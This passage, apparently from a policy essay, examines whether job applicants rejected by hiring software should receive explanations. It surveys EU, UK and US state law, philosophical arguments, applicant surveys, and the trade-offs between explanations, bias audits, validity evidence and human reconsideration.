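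The table covers an applicant whom a manager rejects because of a low score, without reading the application.

| Regime | Does the applicant get reasons? | Has anyone enforced the right? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR | Yes, on request, if the employer drew strongly on the score | Yes, in credit and for Uber drivers; no known case about hiring |
| EU, AI Act Article 86 | Yes, on request, but probably only from December 2027 and not for many older tools | No known case |
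| UK, Article 22C | Yes, without having to ask | No known case |
| California, privacy rules | Yes, on request from January 2027, except for trade secrets | Not yet in force |
| California, civil rights rules | No | No right to reasons to enforce |
| Illinois | No, only notice, plus a general explanation before an AI-analysed video interview | No right to reasons to enforce |
| Colorado | Probably, within 30 days, for decisions from January 2027 | Not yet in force |
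| US credit reporting law | No, but a copy of the report before rejection if the score counts as one | *Kistler v. Eightfold* is pending |

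## The case for and against duties to explain

Of two applicants with the same low score, one may get a detailed explanation and the other none, depending on where they applied. Whether the law should require an explanation depends on what the explanation is meant to achieve. It could help an applicant correct a mistake, contest discrimination or prepare for the next application. It could also show respect for the applicant as a person, or make the employer more careful about how it selects people. These purposes require different information. Learning that ten more marks would have been enough helps an applicant who plans to reapply, but doesn't show whether the test puts women at a disadvantage.

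### Planning around the rules and questioning them

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) bases that right on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy". People need to be able to tell those with power over them what matters to them, plan their lives to meet the rules, and hold someone to account when the rules go wrong. The interest is strongest in institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, and most people cannot avoid looking for work. Vredenburgh argues that such an interest supports a right only if it faces a real threat, nothing else would protect it equally well, and the burden is tolerable.

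Vredenburgh discusses the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer gave him a personality test and then rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, complained of discrimination to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

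Behm's family managed this with a piece of evidence and no explanation. But Vredenburgh argues that most people in Behm's position do not have a lawyer for a father and would not have recognised the colour as evidence of anything. Similarly, someone who learns that an employer rejected her over her credit score can't object that credit scores are a poor sign of trustworthiness unless she also knows that the employer uses them to judge it.

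*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) also argues that people need the reasons behind a rule. When people see how a model works, they usually judge by intuition whether its rules make sense. But companies often value machine learning because it finds patterns that defy intuition, so intuition can be wrong about which rules are good. The paper therefore calls for explanations of how the developers arrived at the model. In the worked example, the employer would have to say why it gives four points for a year of experience and what evidence it had for that number.

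The right to an explanation that Vredenburgh defends mainly requires a general account of the rules, with free expert help in using it, because tailoring an explanation to everyone would cost too much. Vredenburgh leaves open whether employers owe explanations for most hiring decisions, and considers a single rejection by an employer less serious than a refusal of credit. *No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases people have no such right, whether to an explanation of a specific decision or to one at a higher level. Even if that is correct, legislators could still require explanations because they are useful, as they do with ingredient lists on food.

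### Correcting a mistake

The case for explanations is strongest when the employer has a fact wrong, as with the applicant whose certificate was missing from the record. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes decisions that are wrong about the person from decisions that are wrong given the information available. An applicant can hardly prove that they would have done the job well, but they can show that their CV deserved a higher score. The paper predicts that people will settle most disputes over algorithmic decisions by negotiation rather than in court. To negotiate with a recruiter, an applicant needs specific grounds for objecting.

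Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, objects that people who demand interpretable software usually want something else, such as accuracy or fairness, and can often get it by other means. This is right for the missing certificate, where a copy of the data and a second look by a recruiter would solve the problem without any account of how the software works. An explanation is more useful when the file is long. If software has extracted 130 facts from a CV and a networking profile, the applicant would want to know which of them lowered the score.

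The people who most need explanations may get the worst ones. Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, note that many explanation methods replace complicated software with a simpler version that keeps only its main patterns. The simpler version is likely to fail for unusual people, who may also be the most likely to receive a strange result and ask about it. Edwards and Veale found no research on how often this happens.

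A high average match rate could hide the problem. Suppose the simple version matches the software for 95% of 10,000 applicants, and half of the 500 mismatches fall among 1,000 people with unusual careers. Explanations would then be wrong for 25% of those people and about 3% of everyone else.

### Exposing discrimination

Discrimination is harder for an applicant to see in an explanation, because it shows up when groups are compared. A woman told that she had too little experience would be told the same thing whether or not the software was fair. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) makes a similar point about Amazon's abandoned tool, although an explanation listing individual words could have revealed that tool's bias.

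Edwards and Veale add that individual rights put the work on the person with the least time, money and expertise. They warn of a "transparency fallacy" and compare explanations to privacy policies, which people accept without reading. A job seeker who sends 100 applications and gets 95 rejections would need almost 16 hours to spend ten minutes on each explanation.

Vredenburgh's answer is the free expert, who would work somewhat like a caseworker in a welfare office. If many people like Behm went to the same adviser, the adviser might notice that employers kept rejecting applicants with the same diagnosis. Such a pattern would help people recognise a possible case but would rarely prove one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between Black and white applicants in the pymetrics records, an adviser would need about 1,150 applications from each group. The sample would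 also have to include successful applicants, who have no reason to see an adviser, so only the employer or vendor has the necessary data.

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue that software can make discrimination easier to detect, because investigators can change one detail of an application and run the software again. The same test would not work with a recruiter.

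*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) applies such a test to one decision at a time. It found that the ratio between two scores is a poor way to detect biased decisions, because it ignores how close the applicant was to the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 60 and a CV scores 59 with a woman's name and 61 with a man's. The ratio is 0.97, but the name decided the outcome. Another CV might score 30 and 45, a ratio of 0.67, and fail either way.

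Such tests expose discrimination better than an explanation to the applicant does, but someone has to be allowed to run them. Kleinberg and colleagues say that the benefits depend on suitable legal requirements. A rejected applicant normally has no access to the software, and in the Workday case even the plaintiffs' lawyers received data without ages. The ability to test software is therefore a reason to give regulators and courts access to it, but a weak reason to trust software that no outsider has tested.

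### Advice for the next application

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2018), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it if they disagree, and see what they could change to get a different one. They also see these explanations as a way around the conflict with trade secrets, because the employer does not have to disclose any code.

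It does disclose something about the formula, though. Suppose the applicant knows that they scored 55 and that the cut-off was 60. If the employer says that ten more marks would have been enough and nine would not, the applicant can work out the weight on the test:

10 × weight ≥ 5, so the weight is at least 0.5

9 × weight < 5, so the weight is less than 0.56

The true weight is 0.5. A competitor who collected a few such explanations could reconstruct this formula, but would struggle to reconstruct a model with thousands of inputs. Edwards and Veale similarly argue that explanations built for individual cases are a poor basis for copying a complex system. The secrecy objection is therefore strongest for simple formulas, which are also the easiest for a competitor to invent.

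Applicants may still find a counterfactual hard to use. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) cites an argument by Grote and Paulo that most people lack the statistical knowledge and familiarity with the field needed to interpret algorithmic explanations correctly. "Ten more marks" is easy enough to understand as advice, but an applicant who wanted to contest the rejection would also have to judge whether the test was a reasonable requirement, which the number doesn't show.

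Employers often worry that if they disclose their criteria, applicants will adapt to them. *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* lists this among the main objections to full transparency, along with lost competitive advantage and the exposure of private data. The worry is justified for features that are easy to fake. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants are suitable, and a keyword appears on 80% of the suitable applicants' CVs and 20% of the others. Half of the 320 people with the keyword are suitable. If the employer reveals the keyword and half of those without it add it, only 27% of the people who now have it are suitable, compared with 20% of all applicants.

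Vredenburgh's answer, like Rudin's, is to encourage real improvement by teaching people what tends to cause good results, not just which signs the software rewards. Edwards and Veale add that if only secrecy protects a system, people with money may already have found out how it works. An applicant with a paid CV coach, for example, may already know about the keyword. Disclosing it would then remove an unfair advantage as well as a useful signal. The employer would do better to stop relying on the keyword.

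### How applicants react to explanations

An explanation might matter to applicants even if they never act on it. Some philosophers argue that a decision-maker who relies on an unexplained score cannot give a person due consideration, because the decision-maker does not know which facts about the person affected the score. An explanation that only the applicant sees does not solve that problem, but the applicant may still find it more respectful than no explanation.

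Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 US job seekers to make eight choices each between two imaginary hiring systems. The systems varied at random in who decided, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and what protections they offered. The table shows how much each change raised the chance that a job seeker would choose a system.

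| Change to the system | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
| A human makes the decision, with AI suggestions or screening | 27.2 |
| A human looks again after a rejection, on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| The applicant gets a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

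Participants did not value an explanation or a second look more when the system made more mistakes. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that applicants value such procedures partly for their own sake, and not only as a way to catch mistakes. But they also mention that people may doubt that an appeal would work in a system that often errs. Participants did not have to pay for any protection, wait for it or fill in a form, so their answers may overstate how much they would want it in practice.

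In *Rejected by an AI?*, Malin and colleagues (2025) asked 921 people in Austria to imagine that a company had rejected them for a senior marketing job. The interviewer who chose the candidates was either a human or an AI, and the rejection email came with or without an explanation. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the fairness of the AI's decision at 1.86 without an explanation and 2.18 with one. The latter rating matched that of a human decision without an explanation. Adding an explanation did not significantly improve the rating of the human's decision.

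These ratings are all low, with no group averaging above 2.32 on any question, perhaps because the story described an unpleasant process with overly personal questions. The content of the explanation is more worrying. It said that the leading candidates had at least 15 years' experience in the field, along with senior management and industry experience. The recipients could not check this, and they learned nothing about how the AI had judged their own application. An employer could send such emails to improve its reputation without making its decisions any more accurate.

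Some researchers openly study explanations as a form of persuasion. *When Anthropomorphism Meets Explainability* looks at how explanations and human-like design could together reduce applicants' aversion to AI recruiters. In *Let's Get You Hired* (2025), job seekers who tried a system of AI agents that explains hiring decisions found it fairer than their earlier experiences, partly because they could act on its feedback. One said they would not take an unfair response personally because they would know it came from an AI. That may be good for the person's mood, but it also makes them less likely to challenge the response.

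Piercy and Baumler surveyed nearly 250 people and found that assurances that hiring AI is unbiased fail to convince applicants and may cause resentment, according to the University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows*. Honest detail can also hurt applicants. *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?* (2022) cites older experiments in which rejected applicants who saw their test scores next to those of the successful ones thought the process was fairer but thought less of themselves.

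There is much less evidence on what applicants do with explanations. The evidence from Austria and most of the evidence from the United States comes from imaginary applications, so participants had no real record to correct or rejection to overturn. The employers that spoke to the ICO reported few challenges, but many of them had given applicants little information on which to base one.

### Making employers justify their software

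A duty to explain could also make employers examine their criteria before any applicant reads the result. An employer that has to say why it counts years of experience may find that no one there knows the reason. This effect is plausible but hard to measure, and it depends on the employer having to defend the rule. If the duty only requires a list of factors, a vendor can generate one without anyone having to consider why those factors count.

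London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, doubts that explanation should come first. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, because they knew from experience that it did. If software has been shown to be accurate, requiring an explanation could mean giving up better decisions. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, similarly argue that what matters is understanding why a decision is correct, and that this serves fairness and contestability better than transparency about the algorithm does.

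Employers seldom have the proof that the comparison with medicine relies on. Unlike drug trials, which follow patients who did not get the drug, employers almost never follow the applicants they reject. Cowgill's experiment came closer to a trial because the company interviewed people its own screeners would have turned away, but most employers that buy a CV-scoring tool have no comparable evidence. London's argument therefore supports a duty to prove accuracy, and an employer that cannot prove it has no good reason to be excused from a duty to explain.

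The cost of explaining rejections at scale depends mostly on the checks and reviews that follow. Software can generate 9,500 explanations cheaply. Checking a random 5% of them against the applications, at five minutes each, would take 40 hours. If the explanations prompted 10% of rejected applicants to ask for a review, the reviews would take another 79 hours. The total of 119 hours is far below the 833 needed to read every application, but more than the 97 that an employer with automatic rejection and some checks would otherwise spend. A small employer would find this harder to manage, although its vendor could spread part of the cost across its customers.

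The money spent on explanations achieves even less if they also misdescribe how the software produced a score. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, call after-the-fact explanations "fool's gold" and, like Rudin, prefer readable models, though they accept that these are sometimes less accurate. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, fear that explanation rights create "an illusion of remedy" and ask whether people need a right to better decisions instead. Legislators could answer part of this objection by making employers justify their software to a regulator, who has more time and expertise than a rejected applicant.

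### Should software owe more than a recruiter?

In most private hiring, an employer that rejects someone without software owes them no reasons, so it may seem odd that adding a score should create a duty to explain. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that people hold AI to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent humans are. A recruiter who says an applicant "lacked leadership experience" may have made up the reason after forming an impression. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of software's decisions should be at the same level as the reasons people give each other for their actions, without describing the software's architecture.

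The Psychologist reports research that similarly concluded that people only think they understand human decision-makers better than algorithms. The researchers warn that demanding more transparency from accurate software than from less accurate people could harm society. The magazine notes that this warning applies only if the software really is more accurate.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that AI may be as transparent as people, but denies that this is enough. The hidden part of human judgment is much the same from person to person, and people have had a long time to learn its faults. AI systems differ from each other and change quickly, so their discrimination may take new forms and be hidden in new ways. For example, some language models choose the stronger of two CVs less often when it is presented first. A lawyer questioning a company about its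 recruiters would look for more familiar prejudices.

Some faults also need a technical explanation. If software misses a certificate because it cannot read a scanned document, a reason that a recruiter might give, such as "insufficient qualifications", would conceal the fault. An investigator can examine software in detail without invading anyone's privacy, but cannot examine a recruiter's thoughts that way.

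Equal treatment could mean giving reasons to everybody or to nobody. A Verfassungsblog article argues that public authorities using AI should keep the standard that already applies to human decisions. In public administration, that standard includes giving reasons and information about how to appeal. Private employers usually give rejected applicants neither, so keeping the human standard in private hiring would not help applicants understand or challenge a rejection.

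A better argument for asking more of software than of recruiters is practical, and it holds even if a recruiter's mind is just as opaque. A recruiter who spends 31 seconds on a CV leaves no record of why they rejected it, and writing one would take longer than reading the CV. Software has already stored the inputs and the score. A single tool may also screen people for hundreds of employers, so an error that one applicant finds could affect thousands of others.

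A higher standard could lead some employers to give up the software. Applicants would then get neither reasons nor consistent scores, and in Cowgill's experiment the human screeners would have missed good candidates whom the model selected. Other employers might keep the software but avoid the duty by claiming that a manager makes the decisions, unless the duty covers any score that materially influences the result, as it does under Colorado's new law.

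### Explanations, audits, validity evidence and a second look

A duty to explain competes with other duties for an employer's money and a regulator's attention. A bias audit compares selection rates between groups. Validity evidence shows whether people with higher scores do better at the job. A right to reconsideration lets an applicant ask a person to review the decision. The table applies each to four faults the worked example could contain.

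| Fault | Explanation | Bias audit | Validity evidence | Reconsideration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The record omits the applicant's certificate | Reveals it if the certificate is among the reasons | Misses it | Misses it | Reveals it if the applicant or reviewer notices |
| The weight on experience lowers women's scores | Shows the weight, but not its effect on women | Shows the gap in selection rates | Shows whether the weight is justified | Rarely reveals it |
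| Experience does not predict good work | Shows that experience counts | Misses it | Reveals it, if enough inexperienced people got the job | Rarely reveals it |
| The form has no space for unpaid work | Helps only if the applicant sees what is missing | Misses it | Misses it | Reveals it if the applicant mentions the work |

A bias audit can miss even the kind of disparity it is meant to find. Suppose a tool selects 30% of white men, 50% of white women, 50% of Black men and 30% of Black women, and the four groups are the same size. Men and women both have a selection rate of 40%, and so do Black and white applicants. An auditor who compared only the sexes and then the races would find no disparity, although Black women are selected at 0.6 times the rate of Black men. A rejected woman also can't learn from the audit whether bias affected her own result. She could learn more if her application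 were tested with a different name.

Published validity evidence would answer the question that Selbst and Barocas think explanations leave open, which is whether the rule is any good. It usually comes as a correlation between scores and later performance. Employers can calculate this only for the people they hired, whose scores tend to be high and similar, and that makes the correlation look weaker. If an employer selects on the score, psychologists estimate the effect like this:

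correlation among hires = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation among all applicants, and u is the spread of scores among hires divided by the spread among applicants. If r is 0.5 and hires' scores are half as spread out as applicants', the correlation among hires will be only 0.28. A vendor could fairly correct for this, but the correction assumes that low scorers follow the same pattern as the people who got the job, which is what a suitable applicant with a low score would dispute. A careful publication would therefore give both the observed and corrected correlations and say whether the employer had ever hired low scorers to check the assumption.

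Reconsideration can bring in facts that the software never had and that testing cannot supply. It works best together with an explanation. Vredenburgh notes that people can use an explanation to overturn a decision only if they can appeal, and that without an explanation they may not be able to tell whether they should. The job seekers in the study by Wang and colleagues valued reconsideration slightly more than an explanation, but the reviewer may simply agree with the old score unless the employer hides it at first.

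The results of these reviews are also evidence about the software, but they don't show its overall error rate. Suppose an employer rejects 9,500 people, 190 of them ask for a second look, and 38 of those rejections are reversed. That 20% reversal rate can't be applied to all 9,500, because people who ask are more likely to have found a mistake. Some of the other 9,310 rejections may still have been wrong, and to estimate how many, the employer would have to review a random sample of them too.
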